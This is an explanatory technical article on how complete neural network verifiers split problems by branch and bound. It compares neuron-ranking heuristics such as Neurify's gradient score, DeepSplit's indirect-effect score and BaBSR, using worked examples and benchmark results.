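# Splitting neural network verification problems by neuron importance

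## How a verification problem is split, and why the choice of neuron matters

Neural network verification means trying to prove that a trained network gives acceptable outputs on every input in some region. The region may be all the pictures that differ from one photograph by at most a few percent in each pixel, or all the positions and speeds that a nearby aircraft might have. It contains far too many inputs to try one by one, so testing can find a fault but cannot prove that there is none. A verifier is a program that analyzes the whole region at once. When it cannot solve the problem directly, it splits the problem into smaller ones, and a poor split can turn a short proof into a very long one.

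A verifier checks a property, which is a claim that every input in a stated region gives an output that meets a stated condition. For an image classifier, the usual condition is that the correct label scores higher than every other label. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020) put such properties into one standard form. They add a final layer that combines the network's outputs into a single number f, which is positive everywhere in the region exactly when the property holds. For instance, to check that label 3 always scores higher than label 4, the extra layer subtracts label 4's score from label 3's. Conditions joined by "and" or "or" need a few more layers. The verifier then only has to determine whether the minimum of f over the region is above zero.

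A counterexample is an input in the region at which f is zero or negative. It proves that the property is false, and anyone can check it by running the network on that input. Given enough time and exact arithmetic, a complete verifier always returns either a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier may return neither. Its proofs are valid, but its failure to find one is no evidence that the property is false. Incomplete methods are usually fast, and complete verifiers apply them repeatedly to smaller pieces of the problem.

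### Pre-activation bounds and the triangle

A hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and passes the result, its pre-activation x, through an activation function. The most common activation function in this field is the ReLU, max(0, x). The neuron is inactive and outputs zero when x is negative, and is active and outputs x when x is positive. The ReLU is linear in each of these two phases. If every neuron stayed in one phase over the whole region, f would be linear there, and its minimum could be found with a linear program, which minimises a linear expression under linear constraints and which standard solvers handle quickly. The problem is hard only because some neurons change phase inside the region.

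A verifier computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each neuron's pre-activation. If l is at least zero, the neuron is always active, and if u is at most zero, it is always inactive. In both cases the neuron is stable, and the verifier can treat it as linear. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is called unstable. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (Zhong, Wang and Khoo, 2023) notes that deciding exactly whether a neuron is stable is NP-hard, about as hard as verification. Verifiers therefore use safe bounds instead, which may be loose, so some neurons that never change phase still count as unstable. Good bounds still help a great deal. In a small example from the paper with five hidden neurons, the bounds show that four are stable, leaving only one to split.

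A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to see how the bounds work. Let x1 and x2 each lie between −1 and 1, and let

f = 2.25 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − 0.5·ReLU(x1 − x2).

The property is that f stays positive. Neuron A has pre-activation x1 + x2, and neuron B has pre-activation x1 − x2. Both pre-activations range over [−2, 2], so both neurons are unstable. The true minimum of f is 0.25, at the corner (1, 1), so the property holds, but the verifier has to prove this without being given the minimum.

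The crudest method is interval arithmetic, which passes only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron from layer to layer. Each ReLU here outputs a value between 0 and 2, so f is at least 2.25 − 2 − 1 = −0.75. This bound is negative, so it doesn't prove the property. The calculation allows A and B to both equal 2 at the same input, although A reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and B only at (1, −1).

Verifiers do better with a relaxation, a simpler set of constraints that contains every true behaviour of a neuron and some false ones. The standard relaxation of a ReLU comes from Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced the solver Planet. For an unstable neuron with pre-activation x and output y it consists of three constraints:

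y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, and y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

The first two bound the ReLU from below. The third bounds it from above with the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u), the two ends of the ReLU's graph. Together they enclose a triangle, the smallest convex shape that contains the graph between l and u. The upper line's error is largest at x = 0, where the ReLU outputs zero and the line's height is −ul/(u − l), which is 1 for both A and B.

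Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which adds yes-or-no variables to a linear program, leads to the same triangle. In the encoding that Bunel and colleagues use, a variable δ that must be 0 or 1 records the phase, and the constraints y ≤ uδ and y ≤ x − l(1 − δ) are added to the first two constraints above. Together, the constraints force y to be 0 when δ = 0 and to equal x when δ = 1, so the description is exact. If δ can take any value between 0 and 1, the largest y that the two new constraints permit is u(x − l)/(u − l), which is Ehlers's upper line. Fixing a neuron's phase means fixing one yes-or-no variable, and general MILP solvers also have to choose which one to fix first.

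To get from single neurons to the output, a verifier can use bound propagation: it passes linear upper and lower bounds through the layers and inserts numbers only at the end. With l = −2 and u = 2 the upper line is x/2 + 1. Since f subtracts both ReLUs, a lower bound on f needs the upper line of each:

f ≥ 2.25 − ((x1 + x2)/2 + 1) − 0.5·((x1 − x2)/2 + 1) = 0.75 − 0.75·x1 − 0.25·x2.

The right-hand side is smallest at (1, 1), where it equals −0.25. This bound is tighter than the −0.75 from interval arithmetic because the inputs stay in the formula and x2 partly cancels, but it is still too low to prove the property.

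When a neuron has a positive weight in the output, the method needs a lower line instead. As Shmuel and Katz (2026) explain in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, any line αx with α between 0 and 1 is valid, and a verifier can tune α to improve the bound. A linear programming solver can also use all three sides of every triangle at once, but this takes longer. On the two-neuron network, it also gives −0.25. Shmuel and Katz describe a known limit that tuning cannot remove, the "convex relaxation barrier". Constraints that treat each neuron separately can allow combinations of values that the neurons cannot produce together.

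The corner (1, 1) is a spurious counterexample, because the relaxed network outputs −0.25 there while the real network outputs 0.25. The verifier has neither a proof nor a violation, so it must split.

### The branch-and-bound loop

A split replaces the problem with two subproblems, one in which a chosen unstable neuron is active (x ≥ 0 and y = x) and one in which it is inactive (x ≤ 0 and y = 0). Every input falls into at least one of them, so proving both proves the original problem. Each subproblem has one fewer triangle relaxation, and the new constraint may also tighten the bounds of other neurons, which can make some of them stable without a split.

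Bunel and colleagues described the whole procedure as branch and bound, a method that optimisation researchers have used since 1960. For verification, it works as follows.

1. Take a sub-problem from a list. At the start the list holds only the original problem.
2. Compute bounds on the neurons and, from them, a lower bound on f. If the bound is positive, or if no input satisfies the sub-problem's constraints, close the sub-problem and return to step 1.
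3. Otherwise look for an input in the region at which the true f is zero or negative, for instance by running the real network on the point where the relaxation had its minimum. If there is one, report it and stop.
4. If not, choose an unstable neuron, split on it, and put both halves on the list.
5. When the list is empty, report that the property holds.

The branching heuristic is the rule that chooses the neuron in step 4. It affects the number of sub-problems but cannot make the answer wrong. If n neurons are unstable at the start, there can be from 1 to 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 sub-problems. No chain of splits can be longer than n, and at the end of such a chain no triangle remains, so a linear program gives the exact minimum.

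Bunel and colleagues identify two further choices in any such method: which sub-problem to take next, and how much computation to spend on each bound. The order of the sub-problems matters mainly when the property is false, because the verifier can stop at the first counterexample. To prove a true property, it must prove the property on every sub-problem, whatever the order. Recomputing all the pre-activation bounds after each split gives smaller triangles and fewer splits, but each sub-problem takes longer. Bunel and colleagues found that updating the bounds in only some of the layers was sometimes enough.

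### The same proof in two orders

For the two-neuron network, the formula for f suggests ranking A above B, because they have the same range but A has weight 1 in the output and B has only 0.5. Multiplying each weight by the triangle's greatest error gives the same ranking, with 1 for A and 0.5 for B.

Suppose the verifier follows them and splits on A first. In the half where A is active, the exact expression x1 + x2 replaces A's upper line, while B keeps its triangle. The lower bound on f becomes 1.75 − 1.25·x1 − 0.75·x2, which is still −0.25 at (1, 1). In the half where A is inactive, the bound is 1.25, so the verifier closes that half. It then has to split the remaining half on B, and both resulting pieces have a minimum of 0.25.

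If the verifier splits B first instead, the bound is 1.25 − x1 in the active half and 1.25 − (x1 + x2)/2 in the inactive half. Both bounds are at least 0.25, so the verifier proves both halves without further splits, while still using the triangle relaxation for A.

| Order | Problem | Lower bound on f | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either | Whole region | −0.25 | Split |
| A first | A active | −0.25 | Split on B |
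| A first | A inactive | 1.25 | Closed |
| A first | A active, B active | 0.25 | Closed |
| A first | A active, B inactive | 0.25 | Closed |
| B first | B active | 0.25 | Closed |
| B first | B inactive | 0.25 | Closed |

Counting the original problem, the verifier solves five problems if it splits A first and three if it splits B first. The difference comes from the relaxation's error at (1, 1), where the relaxation had its minimum. A's pre-activation there is 2, the end of its range, where the upper line agrees with the ReLU. B's pre-activation is 0, where the upper line is least accurate and allows an output of 1 although the neuron outputs 0. Multiplied by the weight of 0.5, this error accounts for the entire gap between −0.25 and 0.25. A's large weight affects the value of f, but A contributes no error at the point that blocks the proof, and a ranking by weight does not take this into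 account.

Saving two problems out of five is a small gain, but the effect compounds. If a split doesn't improve the bound in either half, the verifier has two problems as hard as the original, and each needs all the splits that the original needed. Ten such splits in a row would multiply the work by 1,024. Something close to this happens in practice. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2020) reports that many possible splits produce a sub-problem, and sometimes two, that takes about as long to solve as the original or longer.

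A verifier can also split the input region instead of a neuron. This is less effective on the two-neuron network, where halving the range of x1 or x2 and recomputing the triangles leaves a bound of about −0.08 on the half that contains (1, 1). Input splits have advantages on networks with few inputs, since tighter input ranges tighten the bounds in every layer. But Wu and colleagues note that with hundreds or thousands of inputs, halving the range of one input fixes very few neurons. Verifiers therefore mostly split on ReLUs for image networks, and there can be thousands of candidates at each step.

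### Why the worst case is exponential

Since each of n unstable neurons has two phases, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, each of them a linear program. For 300 neurons that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Some of these combinations may be impossible. With two inputs and a single hidden layer of 300 neurons, the input plane is divided by 300 lines into at most 45,151 pieces, one for each combination that can occur. In general, with m neurons in each hidden layer, the number of pieces grows roughly as m raised to the product of the number of inputs and the number of hidden layers. For a small image of 28 by 28 pixels, the exponent is already 784 with one hidden layer.

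A fast method that avoids the enumeration altogether is unlikely to exist, because verification, posed as the question "is there a counterexample?", is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose positive answers are quick to check given the right evidence. NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all of NP, which most computer scientists think impossible. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued for this result in *Reluplex* by rewriting a standard NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, as a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three true-or-false statements to hold. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3) equals 1 if any of the three statements is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up these expressions, so its output reaches the number of clauses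 exactly when the inputs satisfy the whole formula. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output reaches that number would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

*Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired gaps in the original argument. One gap concerned the inputs, which can be any numbers between 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues had added a small device to keep them near the two ends, but it also allows the value one half, and when every input is one half, every clause counts as satisfied, even if the formula has no solution. Another gap was that nobody had shown that a counterexample needs only a reasonable number of digits. The repair, which is instructive for splitting, uses the list of phases as evidence instead of the input itself, because a linear program can find the input once the phases are given. Verification therefore takes only polynomial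 time when the number of ReLU neurons is bounded. Sälzer and Lange also showed that the problem stays NP-hard with a single hidden layer and a single output.

Later work rules out several other ways around this difficulty. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025), plain enumeration of the linear pieces is essentially the best possible method in the worst case, if 3-SAT needs exponential time, as is commonly assumed. The problem can also be hard when there are few inputs. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that finding a violation is NP-complete even for networks with one input and four neurons per layer, where the difficulty can come only from depth. In the same setting, proving the property for all inputs is complete for coNP, the class of problems whose negative answers are quick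 to check. The loop has the same asymmetry, since one input is enough to refute a property, while a proof may need the whole tree of splits.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that slightly disturbing a network's weights does not always make a hard verification problem easy. Even after random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 is added to every weight, no complete verifier can have a polynomial expected running time for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all of NP efficiently. This theorem and the other results rule out a verifier that is fast on every network, but they do not show that typical trained networks are hard. How fast a verifier can be on the networks that people actually train remains open, and those are the only networks where a branching heuristic could help.

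### How Reluplex and Planet handled case splits

Two solvers published in 2017 made exact verification practical for networks with up to a few hundred ReLUs. Both build on satisfiability solving, which searches for values that satisfy a list of constraints. They search for a counterexample to the property, and if they show that none exists, the property is proved.

Reluplex postpones its splits. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear programs, by temporarily allowing the input and output of a ReLU to be inconsistent. When it finds such an inconsistency, it adjusts one of the two values, which may violate other constraints, and continues. It splits on a neuron only after repairing the same ReLU five times, a threshold that Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. This rule roughly ranks neurons by how often they need repair.

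Katz and colleagues mainly tested Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had five inputs and 300 ReLUs. After Reluplex split on about 10% of the ReLUs, tighter bounds had often fixed all the rest. Even so, proving one property on 41 networks took 1.5 million splits, or about 37,000 per network, and Reluplex ran out of time on four more. In a separate comparison on eight simpler queries, the commercial solver Gurobi solved three within a second each, and appeared from its logs to time out whenever a query required case splits. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Both programs used floating-point arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that rounding errors left Reluplex without a strict guarantee.

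Planet splits more eagerly but with better bounds. A general satisfiability solver, Minisat, picks phases one neuron at a time, and before each new choice a linear program over the triangles checks whether a counterexample is still possible. If none is possible, Planet finds a small set of phases that already conflict and records it so the search never tries that combination again. After each choice, it also pushes bounds through the network to find phases that follow from those already fixed. Ehlers left the choice of neuron to Minisat's own rule, which was designed for Boolean formulas in general. For one image of a handwritten 3, Planet proved in under two minutes that changes of up to 8% in pixel intensity never make the network classify it as a 4. At 12%, it had no answer after four hours.

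Bunel and colleagues later recast both solvers as branch and bound and noted that Reluplex's relaxation is looser than Planet's, because it has only y ≤ u in place of the sloping upper line. With the looser constraints, the two-neuron network takes five problems whichever neuron is split first, since the advantage of splitting B first depended on A's triangle being tight at the right corner. How useful a split is depends on the relaxation the verifier applies afterwards, so a ranking that suits one verifier may not suit another.

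Shmuel and Katz still build on the upper line of Planet's triangle in 2026, but later verifiers have moved away from Planet's general-purpose branching rule. Neurify scored neurons by their gradients in 2018. Bunel and colleagues later used the network's weights and bounds to compute a score for every unstable neuron, which, together with better bounding, made verification almost a hundred times faster in some cases. Marabou and α,β-CROWN have since introduced their own scores.

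## Neurify and DeepSplit: ranking neurons by their effect on the output

Neurify's gradient score began as a rule for splitting inputs. Earlier in 2018, the same group at Columbia University built ReluVal, a verifier that splits only the input region. When its bounds are too loose to prove a property, ReluVal halves the range of one input and tries again on both halves. It chooses that input by estimating how strongly each one affects the output (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018, *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*).

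### ReluVal: halving the most influential input

ReluVal propagates bounds by giving each neuron a lower and an upper linear expression in the inputs. These expressions are exact as long as every neuron is stable. At an unstable neuron, ReluVal sets the lower expression to 0 and usually replaces the upper one with the number u, which discards the dependence on the inputs. On the two-neuron network, where both neurons are unstable, it gets −0.75, no better than interval arithmetic.

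If the bound doesn't prove the property, ReluVal runs the network on the midpoint of the region, in case that is a counterexample, and then looks for an input to halve. It finds bounds on the derivative of the output with respect to each input by working backwards from the output. An inactive ReLU has derivative 0, an active one has derivative 1, and an unstable one can have either, so ReluVal uses the interval from 0 to 1. Multiplying these intervals by the weights, layer by layer, gives an interval that contains every value of ∂f/∂xᵢ in the region. The score of input i is then

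largest |∂f/∂xᵢ| × width of the range of xᵢ,

which limits how much f can change when only that input varies. On the two-neuron network the derivative lies in [−1.5, 0] for x1 and in [−1, 0.5] for x2. Both ranges have width 2, so the scores are 3 and 2, and ReluVal would halve x1.

ReluVal can prove the property here without splitting. The derivative of f with respect to x1 is never positive, so f is smallest when x1 = 1. ReluVal looks for inputs whose derivative never changes sign and replaces their ranges with the two end points. At x1 = 1 both neurons are active and f = 0.75 − 0.5·x2, which is at least 0.25. At x1 = −1 both are inactive and f = 2.25. In a larger network, the derivative would rarely keep the same sign over the whole input region.

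Wang and colleagues proved that cutting every input's range into N equal parts shrinks the overestimation at least as fast as 1/N. Halving every range once produces about 10²³⁶ boxes for a network with 784 inputs, but only 32 for the ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs. This is why ReluVal suits them. On 15 properties of those networks, ReluVal was about 200 times faster than Reluplex on average. It took about four hours on a property that Reluplex had not settled after five days, though on another property the two took almost equally long. Choosing inputs by influence instead of in a fixed order reduced the average depth of the splitting tree by only 11%, but cut the running time by up to 96%. A tree can double in size with each extra level, so a small reduction in depth can save a lot of work.

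On images, the method works only when the allowed pixel changes are very small. Wang and colleagues tested it on a handwritten-digit network with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 512 neurons. They proved 956 of 1,000 images safe when each pixel could change by up to 1, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255. They proved 721 safe when the limit was 2, and almost none when it was 5.

Another way to choose which input to split is to look only at the point where the proof fails. The shadow price of a constraint in a linear program is the rate at which the optimum changes as the constraint moves. On the two-neuron network, the relaxed bound is 0.75 − 0.75·x1 − 0.25·x2, with its minimum at (1, 1). If the lines of the relaxation stay fixed, lowering the upper limit of x1 by a small amount t raises this minimum by 0.75t, and doing the same to x2 raises it by 0.25t, so the shadow prices are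 0.75 and 0.25. *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (Rubies-Royo, Calandra and colleagues, 2019) uses such prices to choose input splits, and reports considerably fewer pieces and shorter running times on the ACAS Xu networks. The method does not solve the problem of having too many inputs.

### Neurify: from inputs to neurons

Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced Neurify, changed both the relaxation and the thing to split. Instead of discarding an unstable neuron's expression, Neurify encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines:

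u/(u − l)·x ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u/(u − l)·(x − l).

The upper line is the top of the triangle, and the lower line runs through the origin with the same slope. Each line's error is at most −ul/(u − l), while the error of ReluVal's constant can reach u. For a neuron that ranges from −2 to 2, the maximum error falls from 2 to 1. Wang and colleagues proved that no straight line has a smaller maximum error. In later layers, where a neuron's lower and upper expressions differ, Neurify relaxes each over its own range.

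*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Arnon and colleagues, 2019) observes that the new relaxation's range doesn't always lie inside the older one's. The lower line falls below zero when x is negative, which allows outputs that no ReLU can produce. On average, though, the computed output ranges on three handwritten-digit networks were about half as wide as those from interval arithmetic.

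Neurify uses these bounds to set up a linear program that checks whether the relaxed network can violate the property. Each output already has bounds in terms of the inputs, so the program needs variables only for the inputs. If the program has no solution, the property holds. If it has a solution that is a spurious counterexample, Neurify splits the problem.

Neurify ranks the unstable neurons using ReluVal's backward pass, but stops at the hidden neurons to get bounds on the derivative of the output with respect to each neuron's pre-activation. It first splits the neuron whose derivative can be largest in absolute value. On the two-neuron network, the derivative lies in [−1, 0] for A and in [−0.5, 0] for B, so their scores are 1 and 0.5. Neurify therefore splits A first, which leads to five problems when three would have been enough.

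For each split, Neurify adds the limit on the neuron's pre-activation to the linear program as an inequality. But a pre-activation in a deep layer is not an exact linear expression in the inputs while earlier neurons are unstable. Henriksen and Lomuscio, who later developed DeepSplit, describe Neurify as splitting neurons layer by layer, starting with the first, which keeps the inequalities exact. If so, the gradient decides the order only within a layer.

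Neurify was faster than ReluVal on 14 of the 15 ACAS Xu properties. ReluVal's time divided by Neurify's ranged from 0.8 to 45 and averaged about 16 over the published table, a little below the factor of 20 that Wang and colleagues state. This speedup reflects both the better relaxation and the new way of splitting. On the digit networks, Wang and colleagues separated the two effects by also running ReluVal with Neurify's relaxation. The relaxation alone let ReluVal solve about 15% more cases on average, and splitting neurons instead of inputs added up to 65% more.

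They also measured how much splitting contributed on a convolutional digit network with 4,804 ReLUs, using 100 images at each size of pixel change:

| Largest pixel change | Undecided without splits | Undecided with splits | Proved with splits | Refuted with splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18 | 5 | 93 | 2 |
| 5 | 58 | 12 | 86 | 2 |
| 10 | 100 | 90 | 1 | 9 |
| 15 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| 25 | 100 | 45 | 0 | 55 |

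At a pixel change of 5, splitting mainly produced proofs. At 10 and above, nearly all of the gain came from counterexamples, which are easier to find when the region is large and violations are common. The largest network in the study, a steering model with 30,000 inputs and 10,276 ReLUs, was also harder to verify at larger pixel changes. Neurify proved that the steering angle stays within 30 degrees of the original for five of ten images at a pixel change of 1, but for none at a change of 5.

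These comparisons are between splitting neurons and either splitting inputs or not splitting, so none of them isolates the effect of the gradient ranking. They show that splitting neurons works better than splitting inputs on image networks, but a different order of neurons might have done just as well.

### What a gradient leaves out

A derivative measures how much the output responds to a neuron. Splitting the neuron helps by removing its relaxation error, which may be very small even when the derivative is large. For example, an unstable neuron that ranges from −0.01 to 2 has a maximum relaxation error of about 0.01, so splitting it gains almost nothing, however large its weight.

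The gradient score also depends on how one writes the network. In the two-neuron example, the term 0.5·ReLU(x1 − x2) is the same function as 2·ReLU((x1 − x2)/4). Writing it the second way raises B's derivative from 0.5 to 2, so Neurify would split B first and finish in three problems instead of five. Multiplying the derivative by the width of the neuron's range, as ReluVal does for inputs, or by the neuron's relaxation error removes this dependence. Both products rank A first in either version, although that is the wrong choice in this example.

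Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Automatic Abstraction Refinement in Neural Network Verification using Sensitivity Analysis*, tested the product of derivative and error directly, in a method that doesn't use splitting. They approximate each activation function with a polynomial, and when the resulting output range is too wide, they use polynomials of higher degree for the neurons or layers with the highest scores. They compared several scores on randomly initialised networks with sigmoid activations, ten networks at each of seven depths. The product had no advantage in the shallowest networks. At the other six depths, it gave the tightest result on 52 of 60 networks. The error alone was best on the remaining eight, and the derivative alone never was. This is only indirect evidence about splitting ReLUs, but it suggests that the derivative is the less useful factor, and that the two work best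 together once a network has several layers.

### DeepSplit: counting the effect on later neurons

The product of derivative and error still treats the neurons' errors as independent. In *DEEPSPLIT* (2021), Henriksen and Lomuscio argue that this misses much of what a split does. They distinguish between a direct effect, which removes the neuron's own error from the output bound, and an indirect effect, which reduces the error in later neurons by tightening their bounds. A split also has a "propagation effect", because the expression now passes through the ReLU itself instead of its lower line, but they left this out of the score after finding that it made little difference. Their 2020 verifier, VeriNet, ranked neurons by the direct effect alone.

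DeepSplit ranks neurons using a version of bound propagation that keeps the error from each neuron separate. Each neuron has a single linear expression, which uses Neurify's lower line at every unstable ReLU. The gap between the two parallel lines, −ul/(u − l), becomes a separate error term labelled with that ReLU's neuron. Later layers multiply the error terms by the same weights and slopes as the expression, so DeepSplit can calculate how much of the looseness at any later point comes from each earlier neuron.

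Write e(i→j) for neuron i's error by the time it reaches the pre-activation of a later neuron j, and e(i→f) for the same error at the output. The lower bound on f is the minimum of the linear expression plus all the negative errors e(i→f). Removing a negative error raises this bound, and removing a positive one does nothing for it, so for a property with a single output f the direct score is

direct(i) = −e(i→f) if e(i→f) is negative, and 0 otherwise.

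For the indirect score, DeepSplit estimates what share of a later neuron's error a split on i would remove:

r(i, j) = e(i→j)/u_j if e(i→j) is positive, and e(i→j)/l_j if it is negative.

The reasoning is that j becomes stable when its upper bound falls to zero or its lower bound rises to zero. If j's lower bound is −4 and i's error accounts for −1 of it, a split on i gets a quarter of the way there, and r is 0.25. The full score is

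s(i) = direct(i) + Σ r(i, j)·s(j),

where the sum runs over all unstable neurons j in later hidden layers. The last hidden layer has no such neurons, so its scores are just the direct ones, and DeepSplit works backwards from there. Because s(j) itself includes j's effect on the layers after it, the score also counts effects that pass through several neurons in turn. When a property has several output conditions, DeepSplit adds up their coefficients and scores them together.

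A small network with two hidden layers shows the difference this makes. Let x1 and x2 again lie between −1 and 1, and let the first layer contain one unstable neuron C, with output c = ReLU(x1 − x2). An always-active neuron beside it passes on the sum x1 + x2. The second layer has two neurons, D and E, with pre-activations

D: 2 − (x1 + x2) − c
E: 2 + (x1 + x2) − c,

and the output is f = 4.5 − ReLU(D) − ReLU(E). Neither pre-activation is ever negative, so f is really 0.5 + 2c, and the property that f stays positive holds. But the relaxation of C has an error of 1, which lowers the computed bounds of D and E to −1. Both have an upper bound of 4, so the verifier treats them as unstable with an error of 4/5 each.

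| Neuron | Direct score | Indirect score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 0.8 + 0.8 | 1.6 |
| D | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| E | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

C's error reaches the output with a positive sign, so it has no direct effect on the lower bound, and a score based only on direct effects ranks C last. But its error at D and at E is −1, equal to their lower bounds, so r is 1 for both and C gets both of their scores. The higher rank is correct. With triangle relaxations, the whole problem has a bound of −0.3. If the verifier splits C first, D and E are both stable in each half, and it proves the property in three problems. If it splits D first, the bound in the active half is still −0.3, so it also has to split E and needs five problems.

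Neurify's gradient score would also rank C first here, at 2 against 1 for the others, but only because of how the network's weights are scaled. If C were written as 0.2·ReLU(5(x1 − x2)), its gradient score would drop to 0.4 and it would rank last, while DeepSplit's scores would stay the same.

DeepSplit can score inputs with the same formula. An input has no relaxation error and so no direct effect, but halving its range narrows the ranges of later neurons. DeepSplit can compare this indirect effect with that of a neuron. To keep the method complete, DeepSplit allows input splits only near the top of the tree.

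### How much the indirect effect gained

Henriksen and Lomuscio tested DeepSplit on seven networks from the 2020 verification competition, VNN-COMP. Three fully connected and two convolutional networks classify handwritten digits, and the other two, also convolutional, classify small colour photographs from the CIFAR10 dataset. The property to verify was always that the classification stays the same when every pixel changes by at most a given amount. The baselines were VeriNet, Venus, nnenum and ERAN, which run on ordinary processors and had each finished in the top three of some category, and Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. All ran on the same 12-core computer with a limit of 30 minutes per case.

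On the fully connected networks, DeepSplit was 90 times faster than VeriNet and 157 times faster than nnenum. It also had 21% fewer timeouts than nnenum, which had the fewest of the other tools. On the convolutional networks, it was 7.4 times faster than nnenum and 12.3 times faster than VeriNet, with 34% fewer timeouts than ERAN in its complete mode. Henriksen and Lomuscio summarise this as a speedup of one to two orders of magnitude. They calculated each speedup from the cases that each tool solved fastest, which may differ between the two, so the figures describe overall throughput more than the gain on a typical property.

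On the convolutional networks, ERAN proved 251 properties and DeepSplit 240, but DeepSplit led in total because it refuted 42 false properties and ERAN only three. In the competition, ERAN had used an adversarial attack to find counterexamples, but Henriksen and Lomuscio couldn't find that version of the code and ran ERAN without the attack. They also left out verifiers that rely on graphics processors. They did not rerun Neurify or ReluVal because VeriNet had already outperformed Neurify, which had outperformed ReluVal.

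The overall speedups don't isolate the new ranking's contribution, because DeepSplit also has better bounds and a better linear program. It combines the error-tracking propagation with a second one that works backwards from each neuron and often gives tighter bounds. When it splits a neuron in a deep layer, it writes the split inequality with a variable between 0 and 1 for each earlier error, whereas VeriNet assumed the worst value of every error separately. All the inequalities share these variables, so each error must have the same value in all of them.

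To separate these contributions, Henriksen and Lomuscio switched them off one at a time on a digit network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons:

| Version | Cases solved | Time (seconds) | Average number of branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DeepSplit | 75 | 31.6 | 8,643 |
| Direct score only | 75 | 429.9 | 174,040 |
| VeriNet's split inequalities | 75 | 184.7 | 82,966 |
| No backward bounds | 72 | 5,568.3 | 1,470,569 |

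This is much better evidence for a ranking than anything in the Neurify experiments, because the first two versions differ only in the score and solve the same number of cases. Adding the indirect effect made the search 13.6 times faster and cut the number of branches by a factor of 20. The tighter bounds had a larger effect, a factor of 176. However, the test used only one network with two hidden layers, so a split can affect neurons in at most one later hidden layer. The result doesn't show whether the estimate stays accurate in deeper networks, where it passes through many layers of approximations.

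### Cutting the input region along a neuron's boundary

Work on input splitting has continued for networks with few inputs. Halving an input's range only cuts parallel to the axes, which can keep a proof from finishing whichever inputs are chosen. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, illustrate this with a network that computes the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1 as x + ReLU(y − x). The output never exceeds 1. But however often a verifier halves the ranges of x and y, the box in the corner at (1, 1) still contains points on both sides of the line y = x, so the neuron remains unstable there. If the box has sides s and t, the relaxation gives an upper bound of 1 + st/(s + t), which is always above 1, so the proof never finishes. A single cut along the line y = x makes the neuron linear on each side, and the verifier can then prove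 that the output never exceeds 1.

Their verifier, DCut, makes cuts of this kind. It scores the unstable neurons by their bounds and weights, picks the highest-scoring one, and takes the linear expressions that bound its pre-activation. The neuron must be active where the lower expression is at least zero and inactive where the upper one is at most zero. For a neuron in the first layer, the two expressions are identical, so these two regions cover all inputs. For a neuron in a deeper layer, there may be a third region between them where the phase is undetermined.

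Neurify also adds such inequalities to its linear program, but its bound propagation still uses the original box. DCut instead changes the coordinates so that one new axis is perpendicular to the cut. The cut then becomes a limit on one variable, which bound propagation can use directly. DCut needs a linear program only to find the region's limits in the new coordinates, and that program contains the inputs and earlier cuts but no neurons. DCut then repeats the propagation in the original coordinates, keeping the tightest bounds so far. Hjort and Rezine prove that the answers are sound, but they don't guarantee that the search ends.

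The paper compares DCut only with ReluVal and only on ACAS Xu. DCut needed fewer sub-problems in 93.5% of the instances, where an instance is one property on one network. The reduction was sometimes very large, as in one instance where DCut closed 64 sub-problems and ReluVal closed 33,000. Some of the reduction may come from Neurify's tighter relaxation, which DCut uses, rather than from the cuts. If ReluVal ran with its original bounds, it was at a disadvantage before the first split. The average depth of the sub-problems was lower with DCut in only 45.8% of the instances (23% on the first ACAS Xu property and 87% on the third), although the paper's conclusion says that DCut lowers it.

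Reducing the number of sub-problems rarely saved time. DCut was faster than ReluVal in only 11.6% of the instances, because solving linear programs for every cut takes longer than halving a range. Most instances (90.6%) took less than ten seconds anyway. Hjort and Rezine suggest halving ranges for most properties and using hyperplane cuts when the answer depends on a strong relation between several inputs, as in the network that picks the larger of two numbers.

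## α,β-CROWN: estimating the gain from a split, then testing a shortlist

DeepSplit scores a neuron by tracing its relaxation error forward through the network. BaBSR, a rule that Bunel and colleagues published in 2020, directly estimates how much the lower bound on f would rise if the verifier fixed the neuron's phase. Many complete verifiers have used BaBSR since, including α,β-CROWN, which won the VNN-COMP competition in 2021 and 2024. Its published core works with either BaBSR or a refinement called FSB.

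### BaBSR: one backward pass for all neurons

The most reliable way to choose a neuron is to try splitting every unstable one, compute a bound for both halves of each split, and pick the neuron with the best result. Optimisation researchers call this strong branching. With 3,000 unstable neurons, a single choice takes 6,000 bound computations, so BaBSR uses a rough estimate instead.

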